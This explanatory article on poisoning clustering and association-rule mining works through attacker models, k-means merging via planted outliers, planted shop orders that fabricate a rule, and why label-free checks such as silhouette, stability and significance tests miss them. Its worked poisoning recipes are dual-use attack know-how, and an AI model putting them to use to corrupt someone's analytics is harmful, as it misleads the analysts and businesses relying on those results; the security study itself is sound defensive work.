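# Poisoning of clustering and association-rule mining by injected and altered data

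## What do clustering and association-rule mining compute, and who can alter their input?

Clustering and association-rule mining are two standard ways to find structure in unlabelled data. Clustering sorts similar records into groups. A shop can use it to find kinds of customer, and an antivirus company can use it to find families of malicious software. Association-rule mining finds things that often occur together. The textbook example is the shopping basket, where buyers of one product often buy another. Both methods belong to unsupervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm gets records with no correct answers attached. A spam filter, by contrast, learns from emails that people have already marked as spam or not.

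The records usually come from people the analyst does not control, such as shoppers or malware authors. Someone who can add or change a few of the records an algorithm learns from may therefore be able to change its output. Researchers call this poisoning. How much a few records can change the output depends on what the algorithm computes from them.

### Points, distances and clusters

A data point is a record written as a list of numbers, called features. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, described each malware sample by six of them, including how many web requests it sends, how long the requested addresses are on average and how much data it uploads. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. (Without some such step, the feature with the biggest numbers would swamp the others.)

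A record with two features can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a record with six is a point in six-dimensional space. The usual measure of distance between two points is Euclidean distance, which is calculated by subtracting feature by feature, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A cluster is a set of points that an algorithm groups together because they are close to one another. Algorithms define closeness differently, so they can group the same points differently.

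### k-means

The analyst tells k-means how many clusters to find, and that number is k. The algorithm represents each cluster by its centroid, the mean of the points in it, and tries to place the k centroids so as to make the following sum small:

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th point and μⱼ is the j-th centroid, so the sum adds up every point's squared distance to its nearest centroid. *Clustering*, a manual page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes the procedure. The algorithm first picks k starting centroids, which in the simplest version are k of the data points. It then assigns every point to the nearest centroid and moves each centroid to the mean of its points. It repeats these last two steps until the centroids hardly move.

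For example, k-means with k = 2 might run on six points on a line, at 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, from a bad start with centroids at 1 and 2. The sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centroids is initially 195. In the first round, only the point at 1 is assigned to the first centroid. The other five are assigned to the second, which moves to their mean, 7, and the sum falls to 70. The points at 2 and 3 are now nearer to 1 than to 7, so they switch clusters. The centroids move to 2 and 10, the sum falls to 4, and the assignments stop changing.

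Neither step can raise the sum. Reassigning a point to a nearer centroid shortens its distance, and moving a centroid to the mean of its points minimises the sum of their squared distances to it. So k-means always stops eventually, but possibly at a local minimum, an arrangement that neither step can improve even though a better one exists. Analysts therefore usually run it several times from different starting positions. Because the output varies with the starting position, Biggio and colleagues consider it almost impossible for an attacker to predict reliably how k-means will respond to a given change in the data.

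### Linkage clustering and DBSCAN

Hierarchical clustering, in its common bottom-up form, starts with every point as a cluster of its own and keeps merging the two closest clusters until one is left. The variants differ in what "closest" means for two groups of points:

- Single linkage takes the distance between the two nearest members, one from each cluster.
- Complete linkage takes the distance between the two farthest members.
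- Ward linkage picks the merge that adds least to the sum of squared distances within clusters, which makes it a relative of k-means.

A tree called a dendrogram records the merges, and the height of each join is the distance at which those clusters merged. To get a set of clusters, the analyst cuts the tree at some height. Points that remain connected below the cut form one cluster.

Single, complete and Ward linkage do not all produce the same clusters from four points on a line at 0, 2, 5 and 9. All three first join 0 and 2. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest points of two clusters, so it next adds 5, which is 3 away from 2. A cut into two clusters then gives {0, 2, 5} and {9}. Complete linkage uses the distance between the farthest points, so 5 is 5 away from the pair but only 4 away from 9. It joins 5 with 9, and a cut into two clusters gives {0, 2} and {5, 9}. Ward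 linkage gives the same two clusters as complete linkage.

Single linkage can join two groups if just one member of one group is close to one member of the other, however far apart the rest are. According to scikit-learn's documentation, it is not robust to noisy data but is very efficient to compute. Biggio and colleagues chose it as their test case because security tools had often used it.

DBSCAN (density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) does not need the number of clusters in advance. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum count, MinPts. A point with at least MinPts points within the radius, including itself, is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, as do core points linked by a chain of such neighbors. A non-core point within the radius of a core point joins that core point's cluster as a border point. All other points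 are noise and belong to no cluster.

If we add a point at 6 to the earlier six (1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11) and run DBSCAN with radius 1.5 and MinPts 3, the points at 2 and 10 are core points, their neighbours on either side are border points, and the point at 6 is noise. k-means has no noise category, so it must assign the point at 6 to one of the two centroids, and that centroid then moves toward 6.

### Support, confidence and lift

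Association-rule mining works on transactions, each of which is a set of items. Agrawal and Srikant (1994) wrote *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* with supermarket checkouts in mind, but a transaction can also be a patient's list of treatments or the pages someone opened in one visit to a website. An itemset is any set of items, and its support is the share of transactions that contain all of them. A rule has the form "A implies B", where A and B are itemsets that share no items. The rule's support is the share of transactions that contain both A and B. Its confidence is the share of transactions containing A that also contain B.

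Pedreschi, Nanni and Giannotti (2017), in *Data Mining*, a set of lecture slides from Pisa, use five baskets that are small enough to check by hand:

| Basket | Items |
|---|---|
| 1 | bread, milk |
| 2 | bread, diapers, beer, eggs |
| 3 | milk, diapers, beer, coke |
| 4 | bread, milk, diapers, beer |
| 5 | bread, milk, diapers, coke |

Beer and diapers occur together in three of the five baskets, so "beer implies diapers" has a support of 60%. Its confidence is 100%, since every basket with beer also has diapers. The reverse rule, "diapers implies beer", has the same support but a confidence of only 75%, because basket 5 has diapers but no beer.

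High confidence can mislead when B is common. In another example from the slides, 20 of 100 customers buy tea, and 15 of those 20 also buy coffee, so "tea implies coffee" has a confidence of 75%. But 90 of the 100 customers buy coffee, so tea drinkers are less likely than others to buy it. Lift corrects for this by dividing the confidence by the support of B, which gives 0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83. A lift of 1 means that A and B are independent, and a lift below 1 means that they occur together less often than expected by chance. Lift also favors rare items. Two items that only occur together have a lift of 10 if they are in 10% of baskets, and a lift of 1.11 if they are in 90%.

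### How Apriori finds the rules

The analyst sets a minimum support and a minimum confidence, typically 2 to 10% and 70 to 90% according to the Pisa slides, and asks for every rule that reaches both. This is difficult because n items form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty itemsets. The Apriori algorithm of Agrawal and Srikant avoids most of the counting by using the fact that an itemset can never have more support than any of its subsets. For example, every basket that contains bread, milk and diapers also contains bread and milk. Once an itemset falls below the minimum support, the algorithm can therefore skip every larger itemset that includes it.

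So Apriori counts smaller itemsets before larger ones. With a minimum support of three baskets, the first pass over the data above keeps bread, milk and diapers (four baskets each) and beer (three), and drops coke and eggs. The second pass counts only the six pairs that the four remaining items can form. Bread with beer and milk with beer fail, with two baskets each, and the other four pairs pass. The only triple whose pairs all passed is bread, milk and diapers. It appears in two baskets, 4 and 5 (the slides mistakenly give its count as three), so it fails and the search ends. Apriori has counted 13 itemsets, compared with 41 if it had counted every set of up to three items.

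The algorithm builds larger candidates by joining and pruning. Suppose the frequent triples are {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4}, {1,3,5} and {2,3,4}. Apriori joins triples that differ only in their last item, which gives {1,2,3,4} and {1,3,4,5}. It discards the second without scanning the data, because {1,4,5} is not a frequent triple.

To derive rules, the algorithm then splits each frequent itemset into two parts, A and B, in every possible way. It keeps the rule A → B if the support of the whole itemset divided by the support of A reaches the minimum confidence. Support, confidence and lift are computed only from transaction counts, and each transaction adds one to the count of every itemset it contains, no matter who supplied the transaction.

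### The attacker

Nearly anyone can often add a record to the data. The Pisa slides quote a rule from the log of IBM's official Olympics website: visitors who opened the badminton and diving pages also opened the table tennis page, with a confidence of 69.7% and a support of 0.35%. Each visit was a transaction, so every visitor contributed to the data. In computer security, analysts collect malware with honeypots, which are machines they deliberately leave vulnerable so that attackers will infect them, so the attackers choose what goes into the data set.

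Research on this subject began with Dutrisac and Skillicorn's *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings* (2008). They observed that people with something to hide tend to form small clusters on the fringes of normal ones, and showed that a few carefully chosen records can subvert even sophisticated clustering algorithms. The field was still small when Mohus and Li reviewed the literature from 2011 to August 2022 in *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023). Of the 86 papers they covered on attacks and defences in unsupervised learning, ten dealt with clustering, nine of which described attacks.

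In 2013, Biggio and colleagues gave the field its common vocabulary with a four-part model of the attacker, which they tested on malware and handwritten digits.

An integrity attack aims to change how the algorithm groups particular records while disturbing the rest as little as possible. An availability attack aims to make the whole clustering useless. A privacy attack aims to infer information about the people in the data from the clusters. Attacks are also classed as targeted if they concern a given subset of the records, or indiscriminate if any record will do.

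An attacker may have full, partial or no knowledge of each of these: the data, the features, the algorithm and the algorithm's settings (such as the starting centroids in k-means). An attacker who lacks the data can often collect a substitute from the same source, for instance by running their own honeypot.

An attacker can tamper with a classifier's training data or, later, with the cases the trained model judges. Clustering has no separate test phase, so the attacker has to tamper with the data being clustered. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker add at most m records, with further limits that depend on the attacker's purpose. If the records only have to disrupt the clustering, they may lie anywhere within the range of the real data. If they also have to function, as malware does, the attacker can move each one only a limited distance before it stops working.

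**Strategy.** Given the other three, the best attack is the solution of an optimisation problem:

maximise E_θ∼μ [ g(A′; θ) ] subject to A′ ∈ Ω(A)

A is the set of records that the attacker starts with (it may be empty), A′ is what the attacker submits, and Ω(A) contains everything the attacker can submit. θ is one possible combination of the target's data, algorithm and settings, and μ gives the probability that the attacker assigns to each combination. The function g scores how close the result comes to the attacker's goal. An attacker with perfect knowledge puts all the probability on the true θ, so the expectation E is not needed.

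Most of the 2013 analysis assumes that the attacker has perfect knowledge. In theory, this gives the most damage that m records can do, since knowing less never helps the attacker. But finding that maximum requires solving a maximisation problem, which Biggio and colleagues could not do because single linkage has no formula for how the clusters change when a point is added. They used heuristics instead, so the damage they measured is a lower bound on the worst case.

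### How far apart two clusterings are

To say that an attack did damage, one needs a distance between the clustering before and the clustering after. Comparing cluster numbers directly does not work, since an algorithm may call the same group "1" today and "2" tomorrow. Biggio and colleagues compare pairs of points instead. Let Y be a table with one row per point and one column per cluster, with a 1 where the point belongs to the cluster and a 0 elsewhere. Multiply Y by its own transpose Yᵀ (the same table with rows and columns swapped; some authors write Y′), and the result has a 1 for every two points that share a cluster and a 0 for every two that do not. With Y and Y\* for the clusterings before and after the attack, the distance is

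d = ‖YYᵀ − Y\*Y\*ᵀ‖_F

where the F marks the Frobenius norm: square every entry, add them all up, take the square root.

Suppose four points a, b, c and d form the clusters {a, b} and {c, d}, and that after an attack they form {a, b, c} and {d}. The two products are:

```
before            after

   a b c d           a b c d
a  1 1 0 0        a  1 1 1 0
b  1 1 0 0        b  1 1 1 0
c  0 0 1 1        c  1 1 1 0
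d  0 0 1 1        d  0 0 0 1
```

Three pairs have changed: a and c are now in the same cluster, as are b and c, while c and d no longer are. Each pair appears twice in the table, so six entries differ and the distance is √6, about 2.45. When each point belongs to exactly one cluster, the distance is always the square root of twice the number of changed pairs. If the attacker caused these changes by injecting a fifth point e, the comparison leaves e out because it measures only the effect on the original points.

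Counting pairs gives large clusters a lot of weight. Merging two clusters of 50 points changes 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, a distance of about 71, while splitting a single point off a cluster of 50 changes 49 pairs, a distance of about 10. An attacker who maximises this distance will therefore target large clusters. An attack that moves one record will barely change the distance, even if that record is important.

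The choice of measure is still unsettled. The Rand index, an older score, is the share of pairs on which two clusterings agree (three of six in the example), and for a fixed number of points it carries the same information as the distance above. Zheng and Li (2025), in *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study*, tried several measures on convex clustering, a method that gives every point its own movable centroid and groups the points whose centroids coincide. They found that a function based on the Rand index measured an attack's effect well, but normalised mutual information, a popular score from information theory, did not. They also found that moderate perturbations left the clusters unchanged, while larger ones changed them in jumps.

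### Injection, modification and obfuscation

An attacker can tamper with the data by injection or modification. Injection adds new records without changing existing ones. For example, a rival of an online shop places fifty small orders, each for the same two products, so that the pair looks popular. Modification alters existing records or deletes parts of them, as when a clerk with access to the shop's database removes one product from the stored baskets. Mohus and Li make the same distinction in their review but call modification "manipulation". Injection is easier because the attacker only has to behave like a customer, whereas modification usually requires some access to the stored data or control over the people and devices that report to it. The 2013 model covers only records that the attacker adds. Later attacks perturb points in the data set, at first one at a time and then many at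 once. *Sonic* (2024) lists several of these attacks and presents a faster one.

Attacks also differ in purpose. Biggio and colleagues reserve the word "poisoning" for attacks on availability, in which the attacker chooses A′ to make the distance d between the old and new clusterings as large as possible. A competitor poisons a shop's data in this narrow sense by registering fake customers with habits halfway between those of bargain hunters and big spenders, so that the shop's software merges the two groups. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker alters his own records so that they land in a chosen existing cluster while the rest of the clustering stays the same. He specifies this target clustering and makes the distance to it as small as possible. For example, a card thief might keep his purchases so similar to those of students that the bank's software groups him with them. In the wider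 sense of the word, obfuscation is also poisoning, because the thief changes the data to change which group he ends up in.

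## Why does the absence of labels make manipulation hard to notice?

In supervised learning, records come with labels such as "spam" or "not spam", and the analyst can use these labels to look for poisoning. In clustering and rule mining, the analyst has no labels and must rely on much weaker substitutes.

### Checks that need labels

The simplest check is to set some labelled records aside, train the model on the rest and count how many of the reserved records it gets right. If poisoning has damaged the model as a whole, this held-out accuracy falls. In *Data poisoning in action*, a blog post by the security company F-Secure, poisoned points lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple classifier, from 91.5% to 53%. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018), flipping the labels of 20% of the training records in three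 data sets raised the error rate by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Measuring accuracy on clean records would have revealed the damage in both cases.

Without labels, nobody knows the correct clustering. In *Clustering stability*, von Luxburg (2010) attributes the difficulty of even choosing the number of clusters to this lack of a ground truth. The victim usually can't detect manipulation by measuring the distance d between two clusterings, because they have no clustering from before the attack to compare with.

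Labels also let an analyst test records one at a time. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes with spam that contained a whole English dictionary. After training on these emails, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam. When the dictionary emails made up 1% of the training emails, most users would have been better off without the filter. The researchers' defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains the filter on 20 emails with and without a suspect email, and counts how many of 50 other labelled emails it gets wrong each time. It averages the difference over five trials and rejects the suspect email if the harm is too great. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate emails recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two caught every attack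 email and rejected no others.

An analyst can also remove a record from unlabelled data and cluster the rest again, but this shows only how much the clustering changes, not whether it gets better or worse. A record that joins two clusters may be fake, or it may be a real customer who shows that the two groups are really one. A more recent method related to RONI, in *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025), approximates each record's effect on the model's error but still computes that error on labelled records.

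Paudice and colleagues defended their classifiers by changing labels that differed from those of nearby records. Their algorithm finds the k nearest neighbours of each training record and, if a large enough share of them have the same label (at least half in the main experiment), gives the record that label. With 20% of the labels flipped, this brought the error back to about its level on clean data for two of the three data sets and close to it for the third.

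A labelled record has both a position and a label, and a contradiction between the two can reveal manipulation. Clustering lacks this check because an unlabelled point has only a position, and the algorithm derives the point's cluster from that position. Information other than a label can also provide the check. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters poisoned examples out of collections of images and texts, partly by comparing each example with its neighbours, and the pairing of image and text provides the second piece of information that a label otherwise would.

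Without such pairing, the analyst can still look for outliers, points that lie far from the others. But outlier detection can pick out harmless records, as *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) points out, and a card thief who copies students' purchases is not an outlier.

### Planted records are part of the result

Training data affects a classifier's users only through the model, so the analyst can test the model after training and before use. In one of F-Secure's examples, a fraudster places orders with an online shop and pays for them, so that the shop's fraud detector learns to treat his orders as legitimate. He places orders that he doesn't pay for only later, so the shop could test the detector in between.

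Clustering has no separate test phase, so the analyst gets no such opportunity. The planted records are among those the analyst wants to group, and their positions directly affect the resulting centroids or merges. The analyst could cluster only records from trusted sources and then assign all others to the nearest centroid. That would bring back a separate phase, but every new record would have to join an existing group, so an antivirus company couldn't use this method to discover new malware families.

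### Scoring clusters without labels

Analysts do have scores that need no labels. An internal index measures the quality of a clustering from the clustered data alone. One popular index is the silhouette. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, defined it for each point as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the mean distance from the point to the others in its cluster, and b is the mean distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the point fits its cluster well, and a negative score means that it is closer to another one. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The mean over all points gives a score for the whole clustering, and analysts can choose the number of clusters that makes it highest.

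Suppose the real data are 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. They form two obvious groups, and the clustering that separates them has a mean silhouette of 0.87. An attacker now plants a point at 100:

| Clustering | Mean silhouette |
|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12} and {100} | 0.80 |
| {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 100} | 0.14 |
| {0, 1, 2}, {10, 11, 12} and {100} | 0.74 |

The clustering that merges the two real groups scores highest, even if the analyst leaves the number of clusters open. It is also the best k-means clustering with k = 2, because 100 is far enough out. For example, in the merged clustering, the point at 12 has a mean distance of 7.2 to its own cluster and 88 to the other, so it scores 0.92. With three clusters, the first distance falls to 1.5, but the second falls to 11, so the score drops to 0.86.

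Rousseeuw recognized that a single distant outlier can produce a high mean silhouette score. Seven identical points and one distant outlier give a mean of 0.88. With n points, all but one identical, the mean is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as the data set grows. He advised analysts never to take a high mean at face value and to look at the individual scores, where a cluster of one stands out.

The attacker can avoid a cluster of one by planting a second point at 100. Both planted points then have a perfect score of 1, and the merged clustering scores 0.95, compared with 0.90 for three clusters. Pavlopoulos et al. (2024) note that the vast majority of studies average over points. Averaging within each cluster and then over clusters doesn't prevent the two-point attack either. With one planted point, three clusters score higher than the merged clustering (0.58 to 0.47), but with two, the merged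 clustering scores higher (0.97 to 0.91).

Two planted points also defeat a version of RONI that uses the silhouette in place of accuracy. If there is only one, deleting it raises the best possible score from 0.80 to 0.87, so the check works. If there are two, deleting either lowers the best possible score from 0.95 to 0.80, while deleting the real point at 0 raises it slightly. The analyst would keep the planted points and might throw out a real record. On labelled data, RONI may similarly miss poisoned records that do little harm individually but a lot together, according to *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018).

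### A planted rule passes a significance test

Association rules are even harder to question, because support and confidence are calculated from exact counts. If a shop has 1,000 real baskets, of which 20 contain product A, 100 contain product B and 2 contain both, the number expected by chance, then the rule "A implies B" has a confidence of 10% and a lift of 1. Suppose a rival then places fifty orders for both products. Now 70 of the 1,050 baskets contain A, 150 contain B and 52 contain both. The rule has a support of 5%, a confidence of 74% and a lift of 5.2, which is enough to pass typical minimums.

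A careful analyst may run a significance test to see how likely so many joint purchases would be if A and B were independent. The usual chi-squared statistic was 0 before the attack and is now about 220, when anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test correctly shows that A and B occur together in the data far more often than independence predicts. But it only guards against patterns that arise by chance, and the rival placed these orders deliberately. The test also assumes that the baskets are independent of one another. Fifty orders by one rival violate that assumption, but the lists of items don't show that the orders came from the same buyer.

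Holding out data doesn't expose the manipulation. If the analyst splits the baskets into two random halves, each half contains about 25 planted orders, and the rule appears in both.

### Labelled data can be poisoned too

Labels do not always reveal poisoning in supervised learning. RONI failed against another attack by Nelson and colleagues, who filled the attack emails with words from one future message that the attacker wanted to block, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Because the attack targeted that message, the harm did not show up on the validation emails. F-Secure needed only 12 poisoned points to make a support vector machine classifier misjudge one chosen point. Attacks of this kind, called backdoors, preserve accuracy on all other inputs. Attackers can also corrupt the labels themselves. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) cites work from 2011 in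 which carefully chosen label flips harmed even classifiers trained to be robust.

Researchers can miss an attack even when they have labels for the clustered data. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes poisoning a neural network that clusters images, so that it misplaces images containing a pattern called the trigger. On one data set, the network's accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 88.4% and 90.2% at every poisoning rate from 5% to 20%. At a rate of 10%, adding the trigger to the images lowered accuracy from 88.4% to 73.3%.

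Labels expose poisoning only if they are trustworthy and the poisoning harms the labelled records that the analyst checks. Paudice and colleagues assume that the defender has a small validation set that the attacker cannot access.

### Random noise and chosen noise

Clusters also change without an attack. Von Luxburg gives the example of running k-means with three clusters on data that has two well-separated groups. If each group contains at least one starting centroid, the algorithm splits one group in about half of runs and the other group in the rest. So a change in clusters from one week to the next doesn't prove that someone has tampered with the data.

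To measure this instability, analysts draw random subsets of the data or add random noise to the points. They then cluster each version and average the distances between the results:

instability = E[ d(C, C′) ]

Here C and C′ are the clusterings of two random versions of the data. A stable clustering is not necessarily safe from attack, because instability is the average of d over random versions of the data, while an attacker wants the maximum of d over all the changes he can make. If one in a million possible changes merges two clusters, random noise will almost never produce it and the average will stay near zero, but an attacker can search for it. Biggio and colleagues therefore concluded that results on stability do not apply directly to security.

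A stable clustering can also be wrong. If the data contain three groups, two of them close together, the best k-means clustering with k = 2 merges those two every time, given enough data. Both von Luxburg and *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) use this example.

Poisoned clusters can be as stable as clean ones. Suppose the data contain 100 copies of each of the six real numbers above, plus ten planted points at 100. The best k-means clustering with k = 2 merges the real groups, and so does the best clustering of nearly every random half of the data that includes at least one planted point. Only about one in a thousand random halves includes none, so the poisoned clustering would almost always pass a stability test.

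Some theory covers worst-case changes. *Data Stability in Clustering* (2011) assumes that the data satisfy a stability condition for such changes, but leaves open how often this holds in practice. *Stability of Partitions Induced by Nearest-Center Assignment Under Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee for points assigned to the nearest of several fixed centres. With centres at 1 and 11, for example, the point at 2 keeps its cluster if it moves by less than 4. But k-means moves its centres, so the attacker who plants a point at 100 can change the clusters of the real points without moving them.

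### How much is due to the missing labels?

The seven numbers help to separate the effect of the missing labels from that of the algorithm. Suppose the analyst learns from a trusted source that the records at 0 and 12 belong to different groups. The merged clustering is then obviously wrong, but k-means with k = 2 still produces it. Now suppose that the analyst has no such information but runs DBSCAN with a radius of 1.5 and MinPts 3. It finds the two real groups and marks 100 as noise. So the damage in this example comes from the algorithm and its settings, and the missing labels explain why it is hard to notice. (DBSCAN is open to other attacks, such as bridges.)

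The baskets and the thresholds for minimum support and confidence determine which association rules qualify, so any correct algorithm returns the same rules as Apriori. The attack therefore exploits the definition of support rather than a weakness in a particular algorithm.

The missing labels matter most in obfuscation attacks. If a card thief's purchases resemble those of students, any method that groups similar records is likely to put him with the students. To tell him apart from them, the bank would need outside information, such as a customer's report of a stolen card, and that report is in effect a label.

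## How far can a few points move k-means?

Planted points can change the output of k-means in two ways. A point far enough from the real data gets its own centroid, leaving the real points to share the remaining centroids. Points within the normal range shift the mean of the cluster they join, and real points near the edge of that cluster may then switch clusters. *Robust Trimmed k-means* (2021) illustrates both effects in a single example, where one outlier takes up a centroid, so that k-means treats two clusters as one, and another pulls a centroid away from its cluster.

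### A distant point gets its own centroid

In the earlier example, a single point planted at 100 made k-means with k = 2 merge the two groups in the data 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12. But 100 is much farther out than necessary. For a planted point x to the right of the real data, two clusterings compete for the lowest sum of squared distances:

| Clustering | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, x} | 4 + 0.75(x − 11)² |
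| {0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12} and {x} | 154 |

In the first clustering, each real group contributes 2 to the sum. Adding a point to a cluster of n points raises the sum by n/(n + 1) times the squared distance from their mean, so x adds 3/4 of (x − 11)². In the second, x is its own centroid and contributes nothing, while the six real points have their mean at 6 and contribute 36 + 25 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 36 = 154. The second sum is smaller when 4 + 0.75(x − 11)² exceeds 154, which happens for x above about 25.1.

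The result also depends on where k-means starts. If it starts from the correct centroids, 1 and 11, the planted point joins the right-hand group and moves its centroid to (33 + x)/4. If x is below 43, the point at 10 is still closer to that centroid than to the one at 1, and the algorithm stops with the real groups intact. If x is above 43, the point at 10 switches to the left cluster, 11 and 12 follow in the next round, and x ends up alone. When x is between 25.1 and 43, running k-means from many starting positions and keeping the lowest sum leads to the merged clustering, while a single run from the correct centroids keeps the real groups intact.

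Larger groups are harder to merge with one point. Let two groups of n points each have means that are D apart, and let the attacker plant m points in one spot. Comparing the same two clusterings as before, the groups merge if the distance from the planted points to the nearer mean exceeds

D √((n + m) / 2m).

A single point must be 7.1 D away to merge two groups of 100, and 22 D away to merge two groups of 1,000. But if the attacker can plant a tenth as many points as one group contains, 2.3 D is enough at either size. An attacker who must stay within the range of the real data, as Biggio and colleagues assume, can't merge the six numbers in this way.

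A larger k does not solve the problem. With k = 3, the point at 100 gets its own cluster and the real groups stay apart, but a second planted point at 1,000 takes up another centroid and the real groups merge again. If k − 1 planted points are far enough from the real data and from one another, they can leave a single centroid for all the real data.

### Breakdown

Statisticians describe this weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean of n points it is 1/(n + 1), according to *Robust Bregman Clustering* (2018), which approaches zero as the data set grows. One added point is enough because the attacker can place it as far out as he likes. A centroid is a mean, and Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, notes that one outlier breaks it down in the same way. He also describes the merger for Gaussian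 mixture models, which fit a bell curve to each cluster. If the outlier is far enough away, it forms its own cluster and the K original clusters merge into K − 1.

*A general trimming approach to robust Cluster Analysis* (García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2008) reports that trimming, which leaves out a share of the most distant points, is more effective than replacing squared distances with a penalty that grows more slowly. It attributes this finding to García-Escudero and Gordaliza's 1999 analysis of the robustness of k-means. An example of the slower-growing penalty is k-medoids, which uses one of a cluster's own points as its centre and adds up plain distances. With the six numbers, k-medoids still merges the groups, but only for x above 37 instead of 25.1, because the merged clustering has a total distance of 30 and the correct one has x − 7.

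*Modelling Data Dispersion Degree in Automatic Robust Estimation* (2014) summarises another theoretical result, that k-means lacks qualitative robustness when there are two or more clusters. Roughly, a slight change in the distribution of the data can cause a large change in the distribution of the centroids.

Hennig doubts that "breakdown" is the right word for the merger. A tight group of points far from everything else looks like a cluster, and he knows of no formal definition that distinguishes a group of outliers from a legitimate cluster. A method that can withstand 10% bad data may also miss a genuine cluster that makes up 5% of the records, such as a new malware family that an antivirus company is looking for.

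He also argues that fixing the number of clusters, k, is a large part of the problem, because no method with a fixed k can be robust if k is wrong for the data. Choosing the number of clusters in a Gaussian mixture model with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, allows reasonably well-separated clusters to survive even a large percentage of outliers. Not every criterion works, however, and the mean silhouette, for example, is highest for the merged clustering when the planted point is at 100.

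### Points inside the normal range

If m planted points at p join a cluster of n real points with mean c, the new mean is (nc + mp)/(n + m). The centroid has therefore moved by

m(p − c) / (n + m).

The boundary between two clusters lies halfway between their centroids, so it moves by half as much if the other centroid stays where it is. (With several features, the boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the line between the centroids, and it can tilt as well as shift.)

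Suppose an online shop has 100 customers who spend $20 a month on average and 100 who spend $80, so the boundary is at $50. A rival registers ten accounts that each spend $49. They join the low spenders and raise that group's mean by 10 × 29/110 = $2.64, which moves the boundary to $51.32. A real customer who spends $51 becomes a spill-over point, now grouped with the low spenders although her own record has not changed.

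When she changes groups, the low spenders gain their highest-spending real member and the high spenders lose their lowest-spending one. Both means rise, and the boundary moves to $51.59. A customer who spends $51.50 would then change groups too, and this would continue as long as there was another real customer just beyond the boundary. But if no real customer spends between $50 and $51.32, the ten accounts don't change any real customer's group.

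The damage depends on how many real points lie near the boundary. It also takes many planted points to move the boundary far. Moving it from $50 to $56 would take 71 planted accounts at $49, ignoring the effect of customers who switch clusters.

### Altering one point

Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, alter a single existing record and try to make as many others as possible change cluster. Their attacker has the data and a distance measure close to the one the victim uses. He does not know how the clustering algorithm works, but he can observe its output. The attack deals with two clusters at a time and moves points from the first to the second:

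1. Compute the centroid of the second cluster.
2. Pick the point of the first cluster that is closest to this centroid. It is likely to lie near the boundary.
3. Change its features by a trial amount, cluster the altered data and measure the distance d between the old and new clusterings.
4. Repeat with other amounts, within a limit for each feature, and keep the one that gives the largest d.

The distance d changes in jumps, because a small alteration usually moves no points from one cluster to another, so the attacker can't follow a gradient. Chhabra and colleagues fit a smooth surface to earlier trials and use it to choose the next one. Zheng and Li later found a flaw in the score. If s of n points move from one cluster to the other, d² is 2s(n − s), which rises only until half the points have moved. The flaw makes little difference to an attack that moves only a few points.

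The limits in step 4 are there to keep the altered point from looking like an outlier. Chhabra and colleagues measure this with Mahalanobis depth, which for a point x and a cluster with mean x̄ and covariance matrix Σ is

1 / (1 + (x − x̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x̄)).

A point's depth with respect to a cluster is 1 at the cluster's mean and falls towards 0 with distance, more slowly in directions where the cluster is more spread out. The point's total depth is the sum of its depths with respect to all clusters. For data with many features, this total is calculated for each feature separately and the lowest value is used. The limits are then chosen so that the altered point is deeper than at least a tenth of the data.

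Their claim that this guarantees the point is not an outlier is too strong for the version for many features. That version would miss an unusual combination of individually ordinary values, such as an adult's height with a toddler's weight in data on people of all ages. Another outlier detector might well catch such a point.

### What the theorem proves

Chhabra and colleagues also prove a theorem about k-means. Let c₁ and c₂ be the centroids of the two clusters, and let x be a point in the first cluster on the side facing the second, so that the angle between x − c₁ and c₂ − c₁ is at most 90 degrees. The attacker moves x to c₂, where it is not an outlier. The second centroid does not move, because the new point lies exactly on it. The first cluster has lost a point, so its centroid moves away from x's original position to c₁′ = c₁ − (x − c₁)/(n₁ − 1), where n₁ is the cluster's original size.

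Now take another point y in the first cluster, on the same side of c₁ as x. Let α be the amount by which its squared distance to c₂ exceeds its squared distance to c₁. If

α < ‖c₁ − c₁′‖² + 2⟨y − c₁, c₁ − c₁′⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, then y is closer to c₂ than to c₁′ and changes cluster.

The theorem does not guarantee that such a y exists, only that it may, because the data need not contain a point that close to the boundary. In the shop, if a customer who used to spend $45 starts spending $80, the mean of the other 99 low spenders falls to $19.75 and the boundary falls from $50 to $49.87. Only a low spender who spends between $49.87 and $50 would change clusters. The attacker would move the boundary further by raising the customer's spending to $50 instead, because that also lowers the mean of the high spenders. The boundary then falls to $49.73, about twice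 as far.

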